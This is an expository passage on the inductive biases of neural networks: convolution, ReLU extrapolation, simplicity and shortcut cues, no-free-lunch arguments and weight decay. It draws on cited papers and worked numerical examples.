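Most architectures impose both hard biases, which limit what a network can express, and soft biases, which make some functions easier to reach in training than others. The same design choice can impose a hard bias on a single layer but only a soft one on the whole network.

### Convolution

Convolution, the standard operation in image networks, is an example. A fully connected layer that turns a strip of 100 pixels into 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, one for each pixel-output pair. A convolutional layer might compute each output from three neighbouring pixels, using the same three weights at every position. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes this as a fully connected layer with some weights removed and the rest shared.

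Whatever its three weights are, the layer cannot respond to an edge on the left of the strip and ignore the same edge on the right, and none of its outputs can compare the first pixel with the last. A network of many layers can do both. Each extra layer of this kind widens the range of pixels an output depends on by two, so fifty layers connect the two ends, and a final layer with separate weights for each position can treat left and right differently. For the network as a whole, weight sharing therefore only discourages rules that depend on position or on distant pixels.

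Weight sharing also makes a layer translation equivariant, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. This helps with birds in parts of the picture where none appeared in training. It doesn't help with unfamiliar backgrounds, because the layer can express a filter for ripples as easily as one for feathers. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Exactness at Inference* that a built-in symmetry holds at any distance from the training data, but only for the transformations it covers.

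In practice, even translation equivariance is only approximate. Many image networks shrink their internal maps by keeping every second value. This reduces the strip 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 0, but if the strip shifts by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and relate the patches to each other by attention, a design that does not enforce translation equivariance. Wilson cites a 2023 finding that trained vision transformers can still be more translation equivariant than convolutional networks, because of effects such as this shrinking.

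A designer can also make the constraint soft by training a fully connected network with a penalty on the weights that a convolution lacks and on differences between the weights that a convolution would share. Wilson argues that soft constraints are generally better. He describes experiments in which a soft preference for rotation symmetry did as well on molecules as an exact constraint after training on very little data, and did much better where the symmetry was only approximate or absent. But with either kind of constraint, the designer has to know which transformations leave the answer unchanged.

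### Outside the training range

The activation function, the nonlinear operation inside each unit, imposes a hard constraint that may not be noticeable in the training data. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of linear pieces. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ray from the origin in any direction eventually enters one piece and never leaves it, so the output along the ray follows a straight line from that point on. The proof covers fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets.

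Six ReLU units are enough to show the consequence. With r standing for the ReLU operation, the following network approximates x² between −3 and 3:

$$f(x) = r(x) + 2r(x-1) + 2r(x-2) + r(-x) + 2r(-x-1) + 2r(-x-2)$$

Within that range, it is exact at whole numbers and off by at most 0.25 elsewhere. Beyond 2, the first three units are on and the others are off, so the slope stays at 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

| *x* | x² | Network |
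|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 |
| 30 | 900 | 144 |

More units would improve the fit inside the training range and bring the final slope closer to 6, the slope of x² at 3. Rocha and colleagues estimate that a trained ReLU network continues the curve as roughly 6x − 9, which is still only 171 at *x* = 30. The network fails even though it uses the right input and the relation between input and output is the same as in training, so the failure involves no spurious feature.

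The result of Hein and colleagues does not show how far from the origin the function becomes linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that for a very wide two-layer ReLU network trained with tiny steps, the slope along a ray at distance *t* from the origin differs from its final value by an amount proportional to 1/*t*. In their experiments with networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions almost perfectly just outside the training range.

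A straight continuation is correct if the true function is also linear outside the training range. Rocha and colleagues show that a ReLU network can continue |x| almost without error if the training range includes the corner at zero. With several inputs, the training data also have to determine the slope in every direction. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network trained on enough data from a linear function matches that function everywhere if the training inputs cover all directions from the origin. They suggest that spurious correlations hurt extrapolation partly because the training data then lack some directions, as when camels appear only in deserts. The fully ambiguous two-feature data from earlier sections have this gap, since no example combines a positive core feature with a negative spurious one.

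Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently, even when the target is the same. Xu and colleagues found that networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well with two layers but not with four, because the extra layers produce higher powers. In the experiments of Rocha and colleagues, a network of sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, fitted x² between −3 and 3 and then levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, did not level off, but its output reached only about 1,100 at *x* = 200, where x² is 40,000.

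Linear growth gives a classifier misplaced confidence. If the gap between two class outputs grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the network assigns one class a probability above 99.99% after 20 units. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the network, confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray. Pixel values are bounded, so their theorem does not apply directly to images. Rocha and colleagues limit the claim of unbounded error to regression networks without normalization. They cite work on eight datasets in which networks with many inputs instead drifted towards a constant prediction as the data became less familiar.

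### Networks before training

Soft biases are harder to isolate, because the trained function also reflects the optimizer and the data. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) removed both influences by studying networks with random weights. They evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by its average frequency, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

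Almost all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units computed much more complex functions as either increased. The shape of the units explains the difference in sensitivity to weight size. Larger weights and biases in a ReLU layer only scale up its output, but in a tanh layer they turn gentle slopes into near-vertical steps, which later layers can combine into rapidly changing patterns.

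Other components also affect complexity. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised it. Layer normalization removed the effect of weight size, and width made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward any frequency by combining sine waves with random strengths. Its random functions looked like noise, and it was practically useless after training, so some frequency bias seems necessary for learning anything.

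These preferences carried over to trained networks. In one task, the network received several whole numbers and had to classify their sum by its remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller divisor, the label changes more often as the sum increases. A ReLU network solved only the version with 10, although it could fit the training data perfectly for the other two. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned a multiplier on each unit's input, which has the same effect as larger weights.

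The same multiplier changed which of two features a network used. Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band next to a handwritten digit, and made the training label proportional to both the digit and the intensity of the colour. With a small multiplier, tanh, Gaussian and sine networks relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate multiplier and fell beyond it. This is strong evidence that simplicity bias depends on the architecture. But finding the best multiplier required test images in which only the digit predicted the label, so the researchers had to decide beforehand that the digit was the core feature.

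Large language models may inherit some of this preference. Teney and colleagues generated sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and found them relatively compressible. Replacing its GELU units with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. Most of their other experiments used small networks, and they do not claim to explain how much of a trained model's bias comes from its architecture and how much from gradient descent.

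### Equally valid cues

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on data in which any one of several features, which they call cues, was enough to solve the task. Their main dataset shows simple shapes that vary in colour, scale, shape and orientation. In training, these cues always vary together, so class 1 might contain only small red squares at one angle and class 2 only medium green ellipses at another. Every cue therefore predicts the label equally well.

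The test set contains all the other combinations, such as a small green ellipse. For each cue, Scimeca and colleagues measured how often a network's answer matched the class that cue indicated. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, each ten times from different starting weights. All three architectures relied heavily on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer used almost nothing else, while the ResNet also used some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the set of cues, scale took its place.

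On photographs of faces, the networks tended to rely most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but this bias was weaker. None of the three cues could explain the networks' perfect accuracy on familiar combinations, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues looked at how much of the parameter space leads to each cue. They first trained ResNets to use a single cue by giving them data in which only that cue predicted the label. They then moved the weights a random distance away and retrained on the ambiguous data. Networks that had started with colour returned to it even after large displacements, while those that had started with shape, scale or orientation gradually switched to colour as the displacement grew. They also traced paths of near-zero loss between pairs of solutions, and found that networks along most of the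 path from colour to orientation used colour.

Their explanation is that simple cues correspond to more settings of the weights. It relies on a bound from Valle-Pérez and colleagues, whose measure of simplicity the previous section introduced. In this bound, the probability that random weights produce a function *f* is at most about

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of *f*, and *a* and *b* do not depend on *f*. Since K cannot be computed, Scimeca and colleagues instead looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error.

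| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

This matches the order of preference in the ResNet. The parameter-space measurements match less closely, because solutions based on shape withstood larger displacements than those based on scale. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it implies that complex functions are rare, but simple functions can be rare too, as parity was in the single-unit network of the previous section.

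The number of weights a ResNet needs depends on the architecture, so the table shows which cues are simple for ResNets. Because their three architectures agree, Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the preference for colour depends only on the cues. But the results of Teney and colleagues suggest that the preference could come from components the architectures share. ResNets and vision transformers normally use ReLU or GELU units and skip connections, and the fully connected network also used ReLU.

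### Availability and predictivity

Features usually differ in how well they predict the label, and a network may rely on a less predictive one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons a network uses a feature. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature alone indicates the right label. Availability covers whatever makes a network more likely to use the feature than its statistical value would justify.

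They built datasets in which they could vary predictivity and availability independently. Each example starts from two hidden numbers, one per feature, which tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. Moving the class averages further apart makes a feature more predictive. Each number sets how far the example lies along that feature's random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Multiplying a feature's contribution by a constant, which they call amplification, makes it more available without changing how well it predicts. They also made features less available by passing them through layers of a random network, which made them harder to recover.

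Because the two features are correlated, even an ideal classifier may use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the available feature than the best possible classifier for the same data did. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. With a predictivity of 0.85 against 0.9 and an amplification 64 times as large, the excess reliance grew with depth. (Depth also affects which rules transformers learn, a matter for the next sections.)

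Linear networks showed little excess reliance, but one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. The earlier two-feature model was also linear, but it could favour the feature with the larger scale because its features agreed on every training example. Here the features sometimes disagree, so the data determine one best linear boundary, and rescaling a feature only rescales its weight.

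For very wide two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues proved that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features at any amplification. They found that a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04, so the ReLU network should be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is amplified more than about 1.24 times as much as the other. The result shows which feature the network favors but not by how much, and it relies on a simplified formula for the ReLU network and on examples close to their class averages. It does not establish Hermann and colleagues' broader claim that such a bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks.

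Networks trained on images showed similar preferences. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet on pictures of a circle and a square, in which each object's colour indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger object, even when that object was less predictive. On images from Waterbirds, they held the predictivity of the bird at 0.99 and varied the predictivity of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all made this drop smaller.

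### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about what convolutional architectures make easy is that the networks classify objects by texture, while people go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues made this claim in 2018 from the results of a cue-conflict test. They used style transfer, which redraws one image in the visual style of another, to produce pictures such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify that picture as a clock, while people tended to call it an aeroplane.

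Later work weakened the idea that this preference comes from convolution itself. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that it depends more on the training objective and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) than on the architecture. For example, blurring some of the images made networks rely more on shape. Vision transformers also showed less texture bias, and models trained on both images and text were closer to people.

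Burgert and colleagues also question the test. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so it covered more of the image than the shape did, and it often included colour and fragments of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The objection about how much of the image the texture covered fits the experiments on availability. Hermann and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which networks relied more on shape as the researchers faded the texture out of the background.

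Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed images to reduce texture, or cut them into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after smoothing and 83% after shuffling nine pieces. It kept only 28% after shuffling 36 pieces, which also breaks up the shapes of an object's parts. With 36 pieces, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%.

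The comparison between cues is less certain than their paper's title suggests. By their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape information. A network that depended heavily on texture could therefore still have done well on the smoothed images. The comparison between the two ResNet-50s avoids this problem because it used the same altered images for both. It shows that training can greatly change what the same architecture relies on.

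Burgert and colleagues found that several models with modern training relied on the cues more evenly, and that models trained on images and text came closest to people. But EfficientNet, MobileNet and ConvMixer, three other convolutional designs, still depended heavily on local shape. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, which may be a core feature in a satellite image of farmland. The review by Burgert and colleagues also cites work in which neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicted how well a network generalizes.

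## Why a general preference cannot identify the pattern that will last

Weight decay, gradient descent and the architecture all favour some functions over others, but they rank functions by properties such as size, margin or simplicity. The claim that such a ranking cannot identify the patterns that will hold outside the training data rests on an argument in five steps:

1. Several functions fit the training data and give different answers on other inputs.
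2. Training picks one of them by a preference over weights or functions, together with chance.
3. This preference makes no reference to which relations between features and labels persist outside the training data. In other words, it is a nonspecific bias.
4. The function that training picks may therefore use a spurious feature.
5. If it does, it gives wrong answers when the relation between that feature and the label changes.

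The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the second does not depend on gradient descent. Wilson describes experiments in which researchers drew random sets of weights until one fitted the training data. The resulting networks were about as accurate on new data as networks trained in the usual way.

The third is true of weight decay because its formula contains only the weights. The margin also depends on the training examples, but only on their positions and labels. Convolution is a partial exception, because its designers built in the knowledge that moving a bird within a picture does not change its species.

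The fourth step uses the word "may" because a preference can select the core feature without being defined in terms of it, if patterns that last also tend to have small weights or short descriptions. Most of the disagreement is about whether lasting patterns tend to have these properties.

### Two worlds with the same training data

The argument is strict when the training data are fully ambiguous, as in Waterbirds without its minority examples. The labels of later images could follow either the shape of the bird or the background, and the training images and labels would be identical in both cases.

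A training procedure has only these data and a random seed to work with. With the same seed, it therefore returns the same network in both worlds. Now consider the later images in which shape and background conflict. There are two labels, so on each of these images the network's answer is right in exactly one of the worlds. Its accuracies on the conflicting images must satisfy

$$\text{acc}_{\text{shape}} + \text{acc}_{\text{background}} = 1$$

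With two classes, a network's accuracies on the conflicting images in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or lower. For example, a network that follows the bird on 35% of these images scores 35% in the first world and 65% in the second. Averaging over seeds doesn't change the sum, and any change to the optimizer, penalty or architecture that raises accuracy in one world lowers it by the same amount in the other. With more than two classes, the sum can be lower, because an answer can be wrong in both worlds, but it can't be higher.

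*From Approximation to Emergence* makes the argument in general form. If some inputs never occur in the training source, two problems can be identical in everything the learner observes but differ on those inputs, so no learner can guarantee a low error on both. Unlabelled images from the test setting do not help in the example above, because they too can be the same in both worlds.

The proof allows one of the two worlds to be more likely than the other. People who collect photographs of birds usually care about the birds, and a designer who knows this can choose a procedure that favours shape. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) accordingly treats the whole problem as a search for assumptions weak enough to be roughly true and strong enough to help.

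### Worlds that almost agree

Exact agreement between two worlds is a special case. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, proved a version for two curves that differ slightly within the training range. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the curves there, σ the standard deviation of the noise in the observations and *n* the number of observations. For any method of deciding from the training data which curve is the true one,

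$$\min_{k \in \{1,2\}} \Pr(\text{correct when curve } k \text{ is true}) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. When ε is zero, the right-hand side is 50%, as in the case of the birds. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, it is 56% for a thousand observations and 94% for a hundred thousand. The limit applies equally to choosing by training loss, by held-out loss or by cross-validation, as long as the data come from the training range.

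The simplest experiment by Aguilar and colleagues uses a sine curve and the polynomial x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!. Between −π and π, the two never differ by more than about 0.007. At 3π, the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796. The researchers trained the same network on points from the sine curve, giving it either x or the pair (sin x, cos x) as input. They compared its predictions between π and 3π with both curves. The errors are percentages of the average size of the true values.

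| Input to the network | Error in the training range | Error outside it if the sine is true | Error outside it if the polynomial is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| sin *x* and cos *x* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |

The second network extrapolates almost perfectly in one world and very badly in the other, and its error in the training range is no lower than the first network's. It succeeds because whoever chose its inputs assumed that the curve repeats. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that an exact enough fit could have told the two curves apart, since the data had no noise. Both networks' errors were too large for that.

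### What minority examples change

If we restore the 240 minority examples, the proof no longer applies to the birds, because the two worlds now have different training data. A landbird over water is labeled "landbird" in the first world and "waterbird" in the second. A procedure can therefore return a different network in each world and be right in both. Even so, earlier sections described networks that fitted their minority examples and still failed on new ones.

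The proof can be adapted to use a stranger world, in which labels follow the background except in 240 particular photographs. Its labels match the first world's on all 4,795 training images but differ on new images where bird and background conflict. The training data do not exclude this world. Hardly anyone would take it seriously, because a general rule seems more plausible than a background rule with a list of exceptions, and this judgement is a preference for simplicity. When the training data include minority examples, a nonspecific preference can therefore favour the core feature, provided that it penalizes the list of exceptions more heavily than the rule for recognizing birds.

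### No free lunch

A contrived rival like this exists for every finite training set. The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s restate this observation in terms of averages. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, including one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

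Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion that all learning methods are equally good. Treating all histories as equally likely assumes that learning is impossible, because two bad breakfasts then carry no information about the third. They do accept that any procedure that takes only data as input must have an inductive bias. But they argue that many standard methods also take a set of candidate functions chosen by the user. Such a method can be justified relative to that choice, because if the set contains a good function, the method will probably find one nearly as good.

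The two-worlds argument still holds despite this criticism because it does not average over all possible worlds. As Aguilar and colleagues point out, it needs only two smooth and realistic candidates, so assuming that the world is smooth does not remove the problem. To remove it, an assumption has to favour one candidate over the other.

### Why a preference for simplicity can be informative

The strongest objection to the five-step argument is that simplicity does favour the right candidates in real data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, define simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Fewer than two in a million random strings of bits have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the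 labels of real image and tabular datasets, the result for most datasets was far shorter than a direct listing of the labels, even including the bits needed to store the network.

They also found a matching preference in networks. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and even untrained copies of GPT-2 favoured repetitive sequences. They then arranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images with no meaningful spatial structure. Convolutional networks trained on these images still predicted well. If data and networks both tend towards simple functions, a general preference for simplicity can help with subjects as different as birds and airlines.

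Wilson draws the same conclusion from a simple curve-fitting example. He fitted polynomials of degree 15 with a penalty that rises with the power of *x*, so that training uses high powers only when low ones fit badly. The penalized polynomials predicted at least as well as quadratics or unpenalized polynomials of degree 15 across three problems and a range of sample sizes.

The objection may also apply to weight decay. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimizing the norm of a network's weights already strongly favors short programs. In small models, however, the solution with the smallest norm can differ from the shortest program. Changing the units of a feature barely affects the length of a rule that uses it, but in the earlier two-scale example it changed which solution weight decay favored.

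### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical case for simplicity rests on how few short rules there are. A rule's description length is the number of bits needed to write it in a code fixed in advance. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most 2ᵏ rules can have a length of *k* bits or less, which is 1,024 rules for *k* = 10. A rule that is wrong at least 10% of the time has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of fitting 200 random examples perfectly, so the chance that any of the 1,024 rules is this inaccurate and still fits all 200 is below one in a million. A short rule that fits all the examples is therefore probably accurate.

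Wilson presents a general form of this reasoning. For a rule *h* with a description of K(h) bits, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R̂(h) is the error rate on *n* training examples and R(h) is the expected error rate. Wilson cites a bound of this type that guarantees an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, for a network with millions of weights.

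R(h) is the average error over the same source that supplied the training examples. Suppose the scenery rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bird rule takes 5,000, and both fit 50,000 fully ambiguous examples perfectly. With δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees an error of at most 8.3% for the scenery rule and 18.6% for the bird rule. Both guarantees are correct, since neither rule makes mistakes on that source. The formula does not apply to the Waterbirds test set, which comes from a different source, and the scenery rule is wrong there half the time.

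A guarantee for another source needs more terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a standard bound in which the error on the new source is at most the sum of three terms: the error on the old source, a measure of how differently the candidate rules can behave on the two sources, and the error of the best single rule for both. A preference for simplicity helps control the first term. In the bird example, the second is at least 0.5, because the scenery rule and the bird rule agree on every training image and disagree on half of the test images. The bound therefore allows an error of 50%, which is the scenery rule's error on the test images.

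Similar inputs do not guarantee success either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes results on learners that have labelled examples from one source and unlabelled examples from another. Ben-David and Urner proved that such learners can need a large amount of data even when the inputs from the two sources are close by two standard measures.

Goldblum and colleagues address whether one learner can do well on many different problems, and they separate this from the failure of a trained model on out-of-distribution examples. Their objection would extend to such failures only if simple features were also the ones that persist, which is a further claim about the world that holds for some tasks and not others. For example, colour was the easiest cue for the networks Scimeca and colleagues studied, and it may be a core feature for recognising ripe fruit but a spurious one for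 recognising cars.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, question the appeal to simplicity even in distribution. They argue that classical theorems connect good generalization to a small or simple set of candidate functions, while recent explanations of deep learning rely on a property of the one function that training returns, such as a low norm. According to the paper, researchers call this property simplicity without a theorem that connects it to generalization.

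As Wilson says himself, his formula holds for any prior weighting of the rules that is fixed before seeing the data, so it does not supply the missing theorem. A code that gives the bird rule 1,000 bits and the scenery rule 5,000 would be just as valid and would reverse the two guarantees. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the related point that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has a simplicity bias of some kind. This criticism does not affect the measurements of Goldblum and colleagues, but it means that their case rests on an observed match between networks and data, not on a general principle that simpler rules are more likely to be true.

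### When the lasting rule is the simplest

Ge, Wang and colleagues make the best case that a preference for simplicity helps models generalize outside the training distribution (*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, 2025). They trained an image generator on images of circles that were large or small, red or blue, and against a light or dark background. The training set covered four of the eight combinations, and the generator also produced correct images of the other four.

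To find out why, Ge and colleagues built a simpler version in which a two-layer network has to return its input unchanged. The inputs lie near the corners of a cube, and the network sees only four of the eight corners in training. The trained network also gave the right outputs near the other four. They then forced other networks to fit the same four training corners but give altered outputs at the rest, for example by moving each of those corners to a random place. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights than the original.

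In this task, a preference for small weights favors the right function because most of the rivals were arbitrary mappings, which usually need larger weights than the identity. But a spurious feature can be simpler than the core one.

Ge and colleagues also proved that training with a penalty on complexity finds the true function, provided it is the simplest function that fits the training source. When it is simpler than every rival by a fixed gap, the error on the new source shrinks roughly like 1/*n*. If a spurious rule is the simplest, the same method converges to that rule, and more data from the training source only make this more certain.

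### Simplicity as compression

Whether the preference helps can also depend on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to send the training labels in as few bits as possible to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a model and then corrects its predictions. On average, the part of the total that depends on the choice of model is

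$$\text{total cost} = \text{bits for the model} + N \times \text{excess bits per example}$$

where *N* is the number of training examples. The excess bits measure how much worse the model predicts than the best possible predictor for the training source.

Suppose a learner can choose among three rules. The spurious rule uses a picture's background, and the core rule uses the animal in it. The environment-specific rule uses clues to where the picture was taken, perhaps small marks left by the camera, and applies whatever pattern holds there. This third rule predicts best in training but fails at a new place. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

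| Rule | Bits for the model | Excess bits per example | Total at *N* = 1,000 | Total at *N* = 100,000 | Total at *N* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 200 | 0.5 | **700** | 50,200 | 500,200 |
| Core | 5,000 | 0.1 | 5,100 | **15,000** | 105,000 |
| Environment-specific | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | **50,000** |

The spurious and core rules have the same total description length at *N* = 12,000, where 200 + 0.5*N* = 5,000 + 0.1*N*. The core and environment-specific rules have the same length at *N* = 450,000, where 5,000 + 0.1*N* = 50,000. Below 12,000 examples, the preference for a short description hurts the learner by keeping it on the spurious rule. Between 12,000 and 450,000, the same preference helps by favoring the core rule over the environment-specific one. Above 450,000, it favors the environment-specific rule.

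The protected range can also disappear. If the spurious rule's excess were 0.11 bits instead of 0.5, the learner would switch directly from the spurious rule to the environment-specific one at about 453,000 examples, without ever choosing the core rule. When the data are fully ambiguous, the spurious and core rules have the same excess, so the learner stays with whichever is shorter, however many examples it gets.

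In Waterbirds, a scenery rule is right for 95% of the training images. By a rough calculation, correcting its errors on the minority examples takes about 0.29 bits per image, or about 1,370 bits for the whole training set. A perfect bird rule would therefore give a shorter total description only if the rule itself took less than about 1,370 bits more to describe than the scenery rule. A pretrained network might meet this condition more easily. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex features, because the network has already learned much of what it needs to describe them.

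### The test on digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch where the formula predicts. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was below five. Each digit was red or green, and the relation between colour and label in one environment was the reverse of that in the other. In some versions, a column of pixels at the edge of the image also held a "watermark", one of a fixed set of random patterns that showed which environment the image came from.

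In the first scenario, the digit always determined the label, while colour alone predicted it correctly 75% of the time. In the second, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone carried no information about the label, and the digit predicted it correctly only 85% of the time. A network that had memorized all 100 watermarks could combine them with the colour to predict every label.

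To estimate the bits for each model, they trained networks on data in which only one kind of feature was useful. They started with a few examples, added more in stages, and summed the extra loss the network incurred on new examples before it mastered the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They then trained ordinary networks on the full task at many dataset sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see which one each network relied on most.

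The networks switched from colour to digit in the first scenario and from digit to watermark in the second, both at dataset sizes close to those predicted. The first switch happened at a smaller dataset size when Marty and colleagues made colour a less reliable guide, and the second happened at a larger one when they increased the number of watermarks. Across all the settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

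This is good evidence that the trade-off governs feature choice in these networks. It is weaker evidence about absolute simplicity, because the bit counts are based on how quickly the same type of network learns each feature alone. The experiment therefore tests whether learning speeds measured separately predict the outcome when features compete.

Marty and colleagues also list limits of their work. The theory considers only rules that use separate sets of features, some of them perfectly predictive, whereas real tasks often have many partly predictive features that interact. The theoretical learner switches abruptly between features, but the networks shifted gradually and used both near the switching point. Estimating the costs requires training many networks from scratch, so the experiments used only small fully connected networks and simple images.

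A designer could respond to the second scenario by limiting the training data so that the environment-specific rule never gives the shortest description of the labels, but would have to know which of the three rules is the core one. Under the formula, both switches are moves to a shorter description of the training labels, although the first improves performance in a new environment and the second damages it.

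## Does weight decay help or hurt outside the training distribution?

Weight decay penalizes memorized exceptions, which should favour general rules, but it can also favour a spurious rule that needs smaller weights than the core rule. Researchers have compared transformers trained with and without weight decay on several tasks, testing them on out-of-distribution data. Which effect is larger depends on the task, the depth of the network and the strength of the decay.

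### Counting brackets or nesting them

The largest of these experiments comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, which trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones, as in a correctly written formula. Every training string satisfies both rules or neither. The test strings satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule.

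| String | Used in | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Training | True | True | True |
| `(()(((` | Training | False | False | True |
| `)()))(` | Training | False | False | False |
| `())(()` | Test | True | False | True |
| `)(()()` | Test | True | False | False |

The last column shows a cruder rule, which labels a string true whenever it starts with an opening bracket. This rule does not fit the training data, because it mislabels half of the false strings.

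The transformers had one, two or three layers and a decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each combination, the researchers trained 30 models, with two different numbers of attention heads (units that each compute their own attention pattern), five sets of starting weights and three data orders. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the training kind. On the test strings, they behaved very differently:

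| Layers | Without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 models followed the first-symbol rule, the others counted | All 60 models counted |
| 2 | Most leaned towards nesting, to varying degrees | Closer to nesting, and more consistently |
| 3 | Anything from counting to nesting | More counting |

Models often followed the rule they leaned toward only part of the time. The nesting rule requires rejecting every test string, but only 28 of the 270 models rejected at least 90% of them, and only three rejected them all.

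Whether decay helped depends on which rule the designer wanted, because a model's accuracies under the two rules add up to 100%, as in the two-worlds argument of the previous section. Decay helped the two-layer models and hurt the three-layer ones if the aim was to check formulas, and did the reverse if the aim was to compare counts.

None of the one-layer models learned nesting. Weight decay made their behaviour more uniform but no more accurate when measured against the nesting rule. About 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket, so the first-symbol rule scores about 55% on that measure, while counting scores zero.

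The paper concludes that weight decay promotes systematic rules, but the simplest rule depends on the architecture and settings. This conclusion is an inference from the outcomes, and it does not explain why the preference reverses between two layers and three.

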